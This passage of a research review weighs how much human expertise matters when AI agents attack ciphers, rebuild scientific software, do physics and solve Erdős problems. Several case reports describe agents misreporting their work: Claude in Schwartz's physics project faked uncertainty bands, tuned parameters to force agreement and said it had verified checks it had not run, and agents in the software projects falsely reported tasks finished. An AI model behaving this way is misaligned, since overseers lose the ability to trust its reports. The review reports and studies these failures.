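Green had doubted whether the speedup would hold outside the paper's calculations. The timings partly address that doubt, but they come from components rather than a complete run.

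The researchers also had a formal proof, which a proof-checking program accepted, that false matches would be very rare. The theorem does not quite fit the attack, because it assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data and covers a longer form of the data than the attack stores. Nasr and Carlini say that their case rests on the measurements.

This work took two researchers nearly a month. Anthropic puts the human effort at several hundred hours, including learning enough cryptography to judge the claim and preparing the paper. The model needed only tens of hours to reach the central idea. Nasr and Carlini believe they would have finished the paper about ten times faster if they could have checked the attack automatically.

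They also got comments on an early draft from six cryptographers, five of whom (Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller, Adi Shamir, Patrick Derbez and Jérémy Jean) had helped devise the earlier attacks that this one extends. Few people outside a leading laboratory could get such experts to review a draft by two newcomers to the subject.

Specialists have the same difficulty with attacks that nobody has run. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (June 2026) described what would have been a far more serious attack on the scheme, because the computation it required would have grown only moderately with key size. They said it relied on four assumptions they had not yet tested. Saarinen (2026) implemented the attack with AI assistance and found that one of the assumptions was faulty, and Nelson and colleagues accepted his finding.

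### Results on other ciphers

After the first two results, Anthropic's researchers had the agents attack other ciphers. One was LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports a new attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 messages (about a billion) and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

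The agents also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where published attacks need more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. They made smaller gains, of less than a factor of ten, against the cipher Salsa20 and against Poseidon and SHA-1, which are hash functions (functions that condense data into a short fingerprint).

The LEA result attracted less attention than the AES one, although it is in some ways more impressive. It turned a theoretical attack into one that people can run, and the researchers can test it by picking a random key and checking whether the program recovers it. When Anthropic announced the result, the researchers had not published the details and were still working out why some keys are harder to recover. The attack doesn't threaten the full cipher, which has eleven more rounds than the version attacked.

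Anthropic doesn't say how many ciphers the agents tried without success, so a success rate can't be calculated from these results. CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that Anthropic built with academic cryptographers, is a better source for that. The agents eventually produced attacks faster than the people in charge could judge them. "We are reaching the limits of our own knowledge," the researchers write in the announcement, and they say that verifying Claude's results had taken up the vast majority of their time for months.

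### How Green and Aumasson judged the results

Green considers the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but he sees no fundamentally new mathematics in it. The agents applied tools that cryptographers already knew, more thoroughly than anyone else had. He finds this modest but also concerning, because other schemes may have flaws that existing tools could reveal.

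Green worries most about public-key cryptography, the branch that includes digital signatures. It depends on a small number of mathematical problems believed to be hard, and he thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that they are. He adds that specialists in lattices or AES may disagree.

JP Aumasson, who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, also calls the HAWK result a meaningful break. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) compares the new estimates with the 128 bits of security that HAWK-512 was supposed to provide, rather than with the earlier estimate of 150. By that standard, HAWK-512 falls short by at least 20 bits (a factor of about a million) and perhaps by as many as 47.

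Both are less excited about the AES result. Green calls it "much, much less interesting" than the name suggests, a modest improvement on work from 2013. Aumasson says it is neither surprising nor a threat, but is worth noting because new results on AES are rare. He suggests the more significant finding may be that Mythos found nothing stronger.

That negative finding is weak evidence of AES's security. The search lasted about a week, used one model and aimed for a publishable improvement on seven rounds. The people running it could give it little technical direction. A longer search directed by cryptographers who know AES well would provide better evidence.

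Aumasson also has more general reasons to expect that language models won't break established symmetric ciphers. In his view, most attacks on these ciphers are variations on one technique, which follows how differences between inputs affect outputs, and researchers have already explored it extensively. Designers also remove the kind of mathematical structure that the HAWK attack exploited. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of additions, rotations and XORs (which compare two strings of bits). LEA consists of the same three operations, yet the agents made enormous progress against a shortened version of it. Aumasson was writing about complete ciphers, which have many more rounds to protect them, so this result doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a lack of mathematical structure hinders agents less than his argument implies.

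Neither Green nor Aumasson addresses how long specialists would have needed to find the same attacks. For AES, they may have needed no extra time. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, a cryptography archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which four specialists improve the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same component of the cipher. Research of this kind normally takes far longer than a day, so they had probably been working on it independently. Their abstract doesn't mention AI.

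Specialists were also close to an attack on HAWK. Saarinen quotes a message to NIST's mailing list from Cong Ling, one of the cryptographers behind the June attack. Ling wrote that a method his group had presented at a conference earlier in 2026 potentially led to a similar weakening of HAWK, and that AI had outpaced them. He also wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". This is fair as a statement about speed, but it leaves out how much the agents relied on earlier human work.

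### The attack made with GPT-5.6

In the mailing-list discussion that followed Anthropic's announcement, Hengyi Luo presented another attack on HAWK, which he said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal human guidance. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, Luo identified himself there as the author of an anonymous paper dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published. His attack uses a different mathematical approach and is weaker than Anthropic's. For HAWK-512, it leaves the attacker with a problem of dimension 385, compared with 257 in Anthropic's attack.

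Luo appears to be a specialist in exactly this area, so this is probably not a second case of an outsider breaking HAWK. Guo and Steinfeld, who edited the ASIACRYPT 2023 proceedings, list a Hengyi Luo among the winners of a best paper award for work on the symmetry of the integer lattice, the structure that HAWK disguises. Van Gent and Pulles describe a 2024 paper by Luo and colleagues that broke one of HAWK's original security assumptions and led the designers to revise it. It is very unlikely that a different person with the same name posted the attack.

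The attack is therefore good evidence that the ability isn't confined to one company's model, but we can learn very little from it about non-specialists. Luo knew which problem to pose and could recognise a promising answer, even if he typed very little. His weaker result also doesn't show that specialist knowledge was unhelpful, because the models differed and his budget may have been much smaller.

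### From these operators to ordinary people

The researchers at Anthropic had several advantages that most people lack. They had an unreleased model and a six-figure budget for each result. Green, a professional cryptographer, remarks that he has neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend. The researchers also knew how to build and run a harness for long research projects. Their employer paid them to spend weeks learning a new subject, and leading cryptographers were willing to read their drafts.

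Some of these advantages won't last. As models improve and prices fall, many more people will be able to afford a search like this one. The operator also seems to have needed little technical skill while the agents were working, since anyone could have typed the three messages about AES.

Even so, the work took more than those messages. Saarinen complains that AI companies make research sound as if it took a single prompt, whereas in his experience nobody can reliably get advanced work that way. He needed perhaps a few hundred prompts over two days to implement the June attack on HAWK. He used different models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the difference. The harness may also explain some of it, because a researcher who understood agents built it and it let the agents run for days between messages.

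If a novice had somehow run both projects with the same model and harness, the HAWK project would have left them with a program that recovers keys, and they could have seen for themselves that it worked. They would have needed help to understand what it meant for the full-size versions or which parts were new. The AES project would have left them with a long technical argument for an attack that nobody can run, and no good way to tell it from the many plausible but wrong results that Green warns models also produce.

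Nobody has given the same agents to novices, specialists in adjacent fields and lattice specialists and compared how many of them recover a key. A fair test would be hard to arrange. Researchers couldn't use HAWK, because the solution is now public and the agents could look it up. They would need a scheme with a serious unpublished flaw, and they would have to know about the flaw in advance to be sure there was something to find.

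## What specialists achieve with the same tools

Cryptographers also direct agents, and their results are the natural comparison for the attacks on HAWK and AES. If specialists get much better results from similar models, training in the field still matters a lot even when agents do the technical work. A July 2026 benchmark allows a comparison at the other extreme, with agents that no one directs.

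### Thirteen results from Tsinghua

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen attacks that agents worked out and that anyone can confirm on an ordinary computer. Most of the team is at Tsinghua University in China. It includes Xiaoyun Wang, a leading cryptanalyst best known for breaking MD5, a hash function then used almost everywhere.

Eight of the attacks are on Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard, and five are on hash functions built from AES. Ten produce a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. The other three find a message that matches a given fingerprint. All thirteen are against weakened versions with fewer rounds. The Keccak attacks reach at most six of SHA-3's 24 rounds, and the AES attacks reach at most seven of ten.

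The most impressive result is a collision for a six-round version of Keccak with a 160-bit fingerprint, a challenge that had been open on a public contest list since 2011. Trying messages until two matched would take about 2^80.33 attempts, while the agents' method takes the equivalent of 2^49.46. At a billion attempts per second, the first would take 48 million years and the second nine days. The contest's leaderboard now lists the solution.

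Another result sounds like Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES but solves a different problem. It finds a collision when AES is used as a hash function and the attacker can choose the starting value, which real uses fix in advance. It does not threaten anyone's secret key. The best earlier estimate for this problem was 2^56 operations. The new attack needs about 2^32, few enough that a laptop found a collision in seconds.

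The thirteen results aren't equally strong. Two, as the team points out, fall outside the range of versions the Keccak contest accepts, and one only reaches the same number of rounds as a 2025 attack. Liu and colleagues consider some of the techniques new to these designs, but they don't think the agents invented a new branch of cryptanalysis. This fits Aumasson's view that language models are unlikely to find entirely new classes of attack on symmetric designs.

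Model use for all thirteen results cost less than $1,000, excluding the researchers' time and the computers that ran the attacks, one of which took more than five hours on a cluster. The team used both open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) and proprietary ones (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). They found the open-weight models more reliable for this work because safeguards on commercial platforms often interrupted it.

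### Giving up and getting it wrong

Without guidance, the models failed in two opposite ways. Liu and colleagues call the first authority hallucination, where a model abandons an approach because it believes the literature has ruled it out, even though the earlier papers ruled out only one version of it. The second is reasoning hallucination, where a model produces a long argument with a subtle error, such as a miscount or an omitted cost.

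The six-round Keccak project nearly ended in the first way, when the model concluded that no attack was possible. A researcher falsely told it that somebody had already solved the problem, so there had to be a method. The model rechecked its assumptions, found one it could drop, and reached the attack from there. The team now encourages the model without making false claims.

Anyone could have typed that reply, since it contains no cryptography. It closely resembles the messages Anthropic's researcher used to keep the AES project going. If the specialist's training mattered here, it was in judging that the model had given up too early. A non-specialist can urge the model on every time, but will sometimes pay for a search when there is nothing to find, and may push the model into the second kind of failure.

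The team guards against subtle errors mainly by having agents first attack versions small enough to break outright. A collision is easy to confirm, and finding one with about the predicted amount of computation is good evidence that the reasoning behind the attack was sound. The researchers rely on the same reasoning for larger versions, which nobody can break in practice, only after it has passed this test.

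Liu and colleagues otherwise only set the targets, provided computing power and occasionally suggested another way to look at a problem. They have released software that follows their method, but they expect this early version to perform worse than their own runs. Someone who downloads it will therefore not get everything that made the project work, though the missing part could just as easily be better software as cryptographic judgement.

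### A cryptographer working on public challenges

Saarinen, the cryptographer who found the faulty assumption in June's attack on HAWK, has also used AI to attack McEliece, a family of encryption schemes based on error-correcting codes. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a contest in 2023 and 2024 to break small versions of these schemes. It labelled each challenge with the work a crude search would take, measured in bits. By the deadline in May 2024, the highest label on any broken challenge was 83. Saarinen has since recovered the keys to five challenges with labels from 129 to 252, three of them in under seven minutes each on a laptop.

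The labels make this result look more dramatic than it is, since a good attack avoids brute-force search. Saarinen's method came out of his experiments with AI. It extends an attack that other specialists had recently published, and it works well only for particular parameters. He confirmed the keys with the contest's official scripts and estimates that they would have earned him $50,000 two years earlier.

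Using AI, he and three doctoral students also wrote software for three new cryptographic schemes, taking one to two weeks per scheme. He estimates that the work would have taken five times as long without AI. This is one person's rough estimate, but it fits the suggestion by Chan and colleagues that specialists gain mostly speed and breadth.

### "AI grinding"

Naskrecki (2026) reports in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* that eight published cryptographic constructions fail at their stated parameters or fall short of their claims. One is a commitment scheme, which should work like a sealed envelope, but the sender can open it to reveal any message. Another is an electronic voting protocol that doesn't protect voters from coercion as its designers claimed. Naskrecki found no attack on three other targets, though their guarantees are narrower than a casual reader might think.

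The project grew out of work by Lukasz Olejnik. In his blog post *AI grinding*, Olejnik says he has a doctorate in computer science and a master's degree in IT law, but no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, which makes him an adjacent specialist. He says Naskrecki "absolutely knows more about algebra than I do" but doesn't mention any training in cryptography, so Naskrecki seems to be an adjacent specialist too. Their work therefore belongs with the HAWK and AES cases as evidence of what people from nearby fields can do.

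One of Olejnik's examples is a scheme for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, which a cryptography journal published in August 2026. Olejnik examined it the same month, and his agents found a serious flaw on the first day. Under some conditions that the paper permits, anyone can usually calculate the secret key from the public key.

The agents propose possible failures and test them, and each one they pass on comes with code and a concrete demonstration. A researcher then decides whether the evidence shows a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the original paper covered. For Olejnik, the hard part is discarding bad ideas. A demonstration can prove that something goes wrong without showing how much it matters, and Naskrecki separates two failures that affect an assumption or a cost estimate from complete breaks. The same distinction came up when Aumasson had language models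 look for errors in papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference. They found problems in most of the security proofs he gave them, but a result can be true even if its proof is faulty.

Eight of the eleven schemes failed, but that 73% rate can't be assumed to hold for cryptography in general. A published research scheme may have had only a few careful readers, whereas HAWK had been open to public scrutiny for more than three years and AES for more than two decades.

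Outsiders have a harder time when they try to prove something positive, because a single demonstration can show that a scheme is broken but cannot confirm a proof. *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (September 2026) concerns ML-KEM, a post-quantum scheme that NIST has standardised. Two engineers, one of them in cybersecurity, produced the paper using several AI models. Neither holds an academic post in lattice cryptography. One of them read the mathematics step by step, and they ran many checks by computer. They acknowledge that no specialist had yet reviewed the manuscript, so readers will have to wait for that review to know whether the proof is correct.

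### A benchmark with no director

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tests what agents achieve without anyone directing them. The benchmark has 191 cryptographic designs, mostly losing entries from four NIST competitions. Researchers already know a practical attack on each of the 49 designs in Tier 1. Only a few of the 142 in Tier 2 have a published practical attack, so the benchmark also includes weakened versions of the Tier 2 designs.

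An agent gets a design's source code and two hours to write a program that breaks it. The scoring system then runs the program against newly generated secrets, and no person or model judges the answer. In tests where a guess would be right half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by guessing about 0.1% of the time. Each model had two attempts at each task and got credit if either succeeded.

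| Model | Tier 1 designs broken (of 49) | Tier 2 designs broken at full strength | Tier 2 designs broken in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 32 | 6 | 24 |

Together, the models broke 14 Tier 2 designs at full strength, but only two of these had a real design flaw. Ten fell to programming mistakes in the sample code and two to gaps in the specification. One of the two flawed designs was SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers, for which two models independently found the same previously unknown way to recover the whole key. The scoring system recorded all 14 simply as broken, and a novice would have counted them all as successes. Researchers had to study the agents' work to tell the cases apart.

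Some Tier 1 successes may also come from memory, since the attacks are public. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme against which specialists published a new attack in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The specialists' attack can work with as few as 11 samples. Four of the six models tried on AIMer succeeded under easier conditions, two of them with 25 samples. None succeeded with 15 or 11 samples, and none rediscovered the specialists' main idea, so the specialists were still ahead on this problem in mid-2026.

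These scores are already out of date. In November the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that one of its unreleased models, using the same setup on Tier 2, had produced the first practical attacks on several designs, including the hash function Blender. Blender had been broken in July, but only because of mistakes in its code.

### What a director could have added

In most of its failures on the benchmark, the agent had found the right weakness but ran out of time before it had a working program. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 designs. In Tier 2 it completed 57 tasks that it had failed before, and in about 49 of those it had already located the weakness during the two-hour run. Fluri and colleagues suggest that modest human help with finishing an attack could raise the scores further. A good programmer could probably provide much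 of that help without knowing any cryptography.

Opus 4.8 also failed on three designs because it tried to recover the whole key when forging a single message would have counted as a break. A cryptographer would probably have noticed the easier goal quickly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents the paper describing the known attack, which comes fairly close to supplying a specialist's knowledge while keeping the model the same. The paper helped on some tasks, mainly by pointing the agent towards an attack it could finish, but hurt on others. On one design, the agent followed the paper's method and missed a much more efficient attack that it had found without the paper. This is a milder form of the Tsinghua team's first failure, in which the literature also steered the model away from something that works. The experiment probably understates what a specialist could add, because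 a specialist could also notice when an agent has gone astray.

The benchmark measures what an agent achieves when the user does nothing after starting it, which provides a baseline for capability diffusion. The agent already breaks most designs with known weaknesses, even when it runs on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. A novice with this setup would do just as well as a cryptographer who also left the agent alone.

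However, specialists had already picked the designs, defined what counted as a break and built the automatic check. A novice starting from nothing would have to do this work or get an agent to do it, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would succeed. It also doesn't measure whether a novice could get access to the models. Safeguards blocked Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and they could use Mythos 5 only because they were working with Anthropic.

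### Cost, choice of target and checking

| Work | Director | Target | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Adjacent specialist | Candidate standard | Recovering keys of a small version |
| Seven-round AES | Adjacent specialists, or close to it | Heavily studied cipher | Partial tests and expert readers |
| Naskrecki | Adjacent specialists | Published research schemes | A demonstration of each failure |
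| Saarinen | Specialist | Public challenges | The contest's official scripts |
| Liu and colleagues | Specialists | Public challenges and shortened designs | Short programs that anyone can run |

The specialists at Tsinghua spent less than $80 on model use per result, while Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its two results, but very little of this gap can safely be attributed to expertise. The Tsinghua team had newer models, and the choice of model makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the benchmark's Tier 1 designs, while Sonnet 5 broke 37. The problems also differed. The Tsinghua team looked for attacks that were practical to run, while the AES researcher wanted to improve on one of the most studied results in the subject, whether or not anybody could run the attack.

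Expertise probably had more influence on the choice of target. An outsider could have found the six-round challenge on the Keccak contest's website. The AES-based problems were harder to find, because someone had to know that attacks were practical on six rounds but only theoretical on seven, and see that a practical seven-round attack might be possible. Olejnik and Naskrecki got around their lack of such knowledge by examining schemes that few people had studied. HAWK was also a well-chosen target.

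The choice of target largely determined how hard the results were to check. A short program can verify all of the Tsinghua team's results in under a tenth of a second, whereas Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours on the AES paper, much of that on checking. If Wang's team had attacked the keys of seven-round AES, it would also have needed partial tests and careful readers, although many of those readers would already have been on the team.

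None of these projects held the model fixed while varying the expertise of the person directing it, so they can't show how much a specialist adds. CryptanalysisBench would make that experiment fairly easy. Researchers could give novices, programmers and cryptographers the same model and two hours to work on the weakened Tier 2 designs, then compare each group's score with the agent's score when it works alone.

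## Case reports from scientific computing and mathematics

Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, so Anthropic's researchers needed weeks to support the claim that it works. Scientific computing is often easier to check because specialists have already written a program that gives the right answers. A non-specialist can have an agent write a new program, run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

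### A Boltzmann solver in a few days

A Boltzmann solver predicts the Big Bang's afterglow by solving linked equations for how light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter change over time. Cosmologists run a solver many times with different assumptions, such as the amount of dark matter, to find those that best fit the telescope data.

A differentiable solver also calculates how its predictions would change if each assumption changed slightly. A fitting program can use this to decide how to adjust the assumptions, so it needs far fewer runs of the solver. Groups of cosmologists had built differentiable solvers with some of the features of CLASS, one of the field's two standard programs, typically over months or years. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted one with all of CLASS's features. He says he could not have written it himself in any reasonable time.

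In March 2026, Mishra-Sharma described how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the solver for him. He and Claude first agreed a plan, which included matching CLASS to within 0.1%. The agent then tested its code against CLASS as it worked, and kept a log of failed approaches so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. Mishra-Sharma checked its progress from his phone, sometimes while queuing for coffee. In a solver, a small error in calculating how the first atoms formed affects every later stage. When the two programs disagreed, the agent could compare them stage by stage to find where they first differed.

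After a few days, the new solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs. That is impressive, but the target was 0.1%, and he doesn't claim to have reached it.

Mishra-Sharma also lists the agent's mistakes. For a while it tested the code under only one set of cosmological assumptions, so the program could have been badly wrong everywhere else without failing a test. It also had trouble with gauge conventions, the choices of coordinates in which cosmologists write their equations. The finished solver still doesn't match CLASS closely enough in some regimes, and he says it isn't fit for production use.

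The testing mistake is the most informative. The agent could have used CLASS to get correct answers for any number of assumptions, but it had not done so. An outsider can easily see that two curves disagree, but is less likely to notice that a test covers too little, because every result looks fine. The agent also produced the graph of its own accuracy over time, and Mishra-Sharma doesn't mention a cosmologist checking the solver, but anyone with the solver and CLASS could repeat the comparison.

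This kind of check is only possible for physics that somebody has already computed. Here, specialists had written CLASS, and the agent rebuilt what it does in a more useful form. A new calculation may have no existing answer to compare with.

### A physics calculation with an expert in charge

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a calculation of that sort. Schwartz is a professor of physics at Harvard, and his account appeared on Anthropic's website on the same day as Mishra-Sharma's. The calculation concerns the C-parameter, a number that summarises the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at a kink in its distribution known as the Sudakov shoulder. Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there, and he chose the problem partly because he was confident he could solve it himself.

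Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts and never edited a file. The work took two weeks in December 2025 and went through 110 drafts and 270 sessions with Claude Opus 4.5. He spent 50 to 60 hours on oversight and estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI.

By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, and in the days that followed, he found serious errors:

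- The formula on which the whole paper rested was wrong. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first and then needed hours to confirm it.
- A graph with convincing uncertainty bands was largely fake. Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother.
- Claude had tuned parameters to make plots agree when it should have looked for the cause of the disagreement.
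- It stated without derivation that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in direct proportion, when the correct relation is quadratic.
- Documents meant to verify the formulas contained terms that appeared nowhere in the paper, and Claude said it had verified things it hadn't checked.

He also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms, the shared blind spot that Catalini and colleagues warned about.

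Schwartz concluded that domain expertise was essential for judging the work. His corrections were often short. To repair the central formula, he told Claude which part was wrong and that it needed to derive a new function from first principles. Claude also couldn't identify which standard cross-checks to apply, but once he named them, it carried out each one in about five minutes. Unlike the messages in the AES project, Schwartz's depended on knowing the field.

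The two physics projects differ too much for a comparison to show how much expertise helped. Both agents made elementary mistakes. Many of those in the cosmology project produced disagreements with CLASS, while those in Schwartz's project looked like valid results. Opus 4.5 is a year old, and newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones may be just as hard for an outsider to detect.

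### Agents in scientific software

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight projects in which people used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly for biology. OpenAI published the collection in July 2026, and each team wrote its own account. Most contributors work in computational biology or on its software, so few count as non-specialists.

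| Project | Who directed it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry (immunology) | Its developers | Predictions of the old version |
| rustar-aligner (RNA sequencing) | Academic and industry bioinformaticians | Output of the program it replaces |
| RustQC (quality control) | Bioinformaticians in industry | Outputs of the tools it replaces |
| HelixForge (test data for genetics) | Staff of the company MinosAI | Accuracy of the mutations it inserted |
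| hifiasm (genome assembly) | An OpenAI employee | Quality thresholds set in advance |
| cyvcf2 (genetic data files) | An independent researcher | Review by maintainers |
| bayesm (statistics) | Three people, one from OpenAI | Agreement with the original, then simulations |
| HI.SIM (simulated DNA data) | An OpenAI employee | Identical output files |

In seven of the eight projects, people spent much of their effort deciding how to test the agents' work and how to interpret discrepancies. The agents' reports that they had finished were unreliable. One team added functions to a statistics package whose results looked plausible, and only further simulations exposed the defects. In the HelixForge project, the test itself was faulty, and the agent responded by changing code that wasn't the problem.

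HI.SIM was the exception. After the first prompt, the agent worked with essentially no human help. It made small changes to the program, built its own tests and required the output to stay identical byte for byte. The final program took 31% less time to run. This fits the prediction that outsiders will do best where results are easy to check, since someone who knows no genetics can tell whether two files are identical. However, the person who ran the project works for OpenAI, and rewriting a program without changing its output is about as well defined as a scientific task can be.

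The collection also includes a failed attempt, which is unusual. MHCflurry predicts which fragments of a protein the immune system can detect, and its developers wanted to move it to a different software library. In early 2025 one of them, Sergey Feldman, spent a week on this with an agent, moved one component and gave up. A year later, agents with newer models completed the move, changing nearly 10,000 lines of code. The new version agreed with the old one on 315 test cases. Feldman thinks the first attempt failed mainly because the models weren't good enough, and less because of the harness. Even in the successful attempt, a human had to do a great deal of questioning.

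Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency but didn't reproduce all the results. OpenAI's summary, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), quotes Brent Pedersen, who directed the cyvcf2 project, as saying that going far in science still takes "expert guidance, understanding, taste, and care."

Christopher Rackauckas, who maintains more than 200 packages for scientific computing in the programming language Julia, reports no partnership with an AI company. In July 2025, he had 32 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on a server. In *The use of Claude Code in SciML repos*, Rackauckas (2025) describes asking them to translate five standard test problems, each with a public description and working code in an older language. The agents ran for almost a week. Two translations never came close to the actual problem, two had the mathematics wrong,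 and he had to rewrite part of the fifth before he could use it. For one atmospheric chemistry problem, the agent handled the first 11 of 66 substances and filled in generic formulas for the rest.

Someone who didn't know the chemistry might have accepted that program because it ran and produced numbers. Rackauckas got better results on chores such as updating documentation and fixing trivial bugs, and he reviewed the changes himself.

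These failures are old, and so is the most systematic study of the subject. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance, tested agents on six widely used scientific programs in late 2025. The agents could fix isolated bugs but had trouble preserving scientific constraints, such as the conservation laws of physics.

By February 2026 Rackauckas was getting many changes accepted every day, while students applying to work on the same projects used similar agents and submitted what he calls "bot spam". Rackauckas (2026), in *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, attributes the difference to knowing the code and the science. In one of the two prompts of his that he prints, he names the faulty formula, says where in the code a better one already exists, points to another solver as a model and lists the tests to run. He caricatures the student version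 as asking the agent to solve the issue and try hard.

Of the case reports, this comes closest to comparing experts and outsiders who have the same tools, but it is one maintainer's impression. He gives no count of the students' failures or his own, and the students may have put in less time.

### Proteins and spectra

The protein design project had a stronger check than any of the software projects, because other companies made and tested the proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. Designing binders has usually taken specialists weeks or months per target. Anthropic's staff gave the task to Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and after that only approved access requests and kept the computers running.

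Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic says is typical. The models produced binders for 14 of the 15 targets. None of their 90 designs for the remaining target, a large, smooth bacterial protein, had confirmed binding.

The campaign involved little human input, but its initial prompt contained extensive instructions on protein design and was about 30,000 tokens long, or roughly 20,000 words. The models could also use thousands of hours on specialised chips. As with the mathematicians' habits written into Rethlas, whoever ran this campaign had expert guidance from the start. Anthropic has published the prompt, so others can reuse it, but the campaign doesn't show what someone could do without it. Anthropic expects expert protein designers would get better results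 by giving feedback along the way.

In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a chemical sample's raw instrument files, which chemists use to confirm a compound's identity and purity. Claude finished its two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% from the contract laboratory that produced the files. In a follow-up, it first reported that four signals had vanished, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

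The laboratory's results make this an independent check, but of only one routine sample. Anthropic calls the prompt short and plain. It is short, but it asks for a Fourier transform, phasing and baseline correction, the steps a chemist would take to process the signal. This test can't show whether Opus 5 would have managed without those instructions, though it might well have.

### Amateurs and Erdős problems

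Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Like NIST's competition, the site gives outsiders a ready-made list of problems, many of which need little background to state.

Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, both in their early twenties, started giving Erdős problems to chatbots in December 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto is an undergraduate at Cambridge and that Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. The Tsinghua cryptographers used a similar trick to revive their six-round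 Keccak attack.

On Christmas morning Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that this was the second time he had made such a mistake. By 4 January they had solved a different problem, number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic, confirmed that the proof was logically sound.

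Price's best-known result followed in April. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history. He thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who saw that it might be important and alerted experts.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Each member n has the score 1/(n log n), and the set's total is the sum of these scores. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that when all the members are large, the total can barely exceed 1. The best upper bound anyone had proved was about 1.4.

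The new method uses a random walk. At each step, the walk divides the current number n by one of its prime-power divisors. Each power of a prime p has probability log p / log n. From 12, the walk moves to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.28 each, and to 4 with probability 0.44. Every number in the walk divides the one before it, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set.

Mathematicians can also run a version of the walk upwards from 1. It visits a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), which is that number's score. Since the walk visits at most one member of the set, the probabilities for its members add up to at most 1, so the total score can barely exceed 1. The formula behind these probabilities was well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had applied it to this kind of problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California,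 Los Angeles, thinks earlier researchers all started in a slightly wrong direction.

Specialists then had to interpret and develop the proof. Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved the earlier limit and had tried to prove this conjecture, told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a general method and applies it to several related conjectures. The eight authors, who include Price, Lichtman and Tao, disclose that GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the 1966 conjecture in an autonomous run, and that a similar run settled another of the problems. AI also helped with further results, though humans supplied some of the main ideas for one of them. The human authors wrote and reviewed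 the final proofs.

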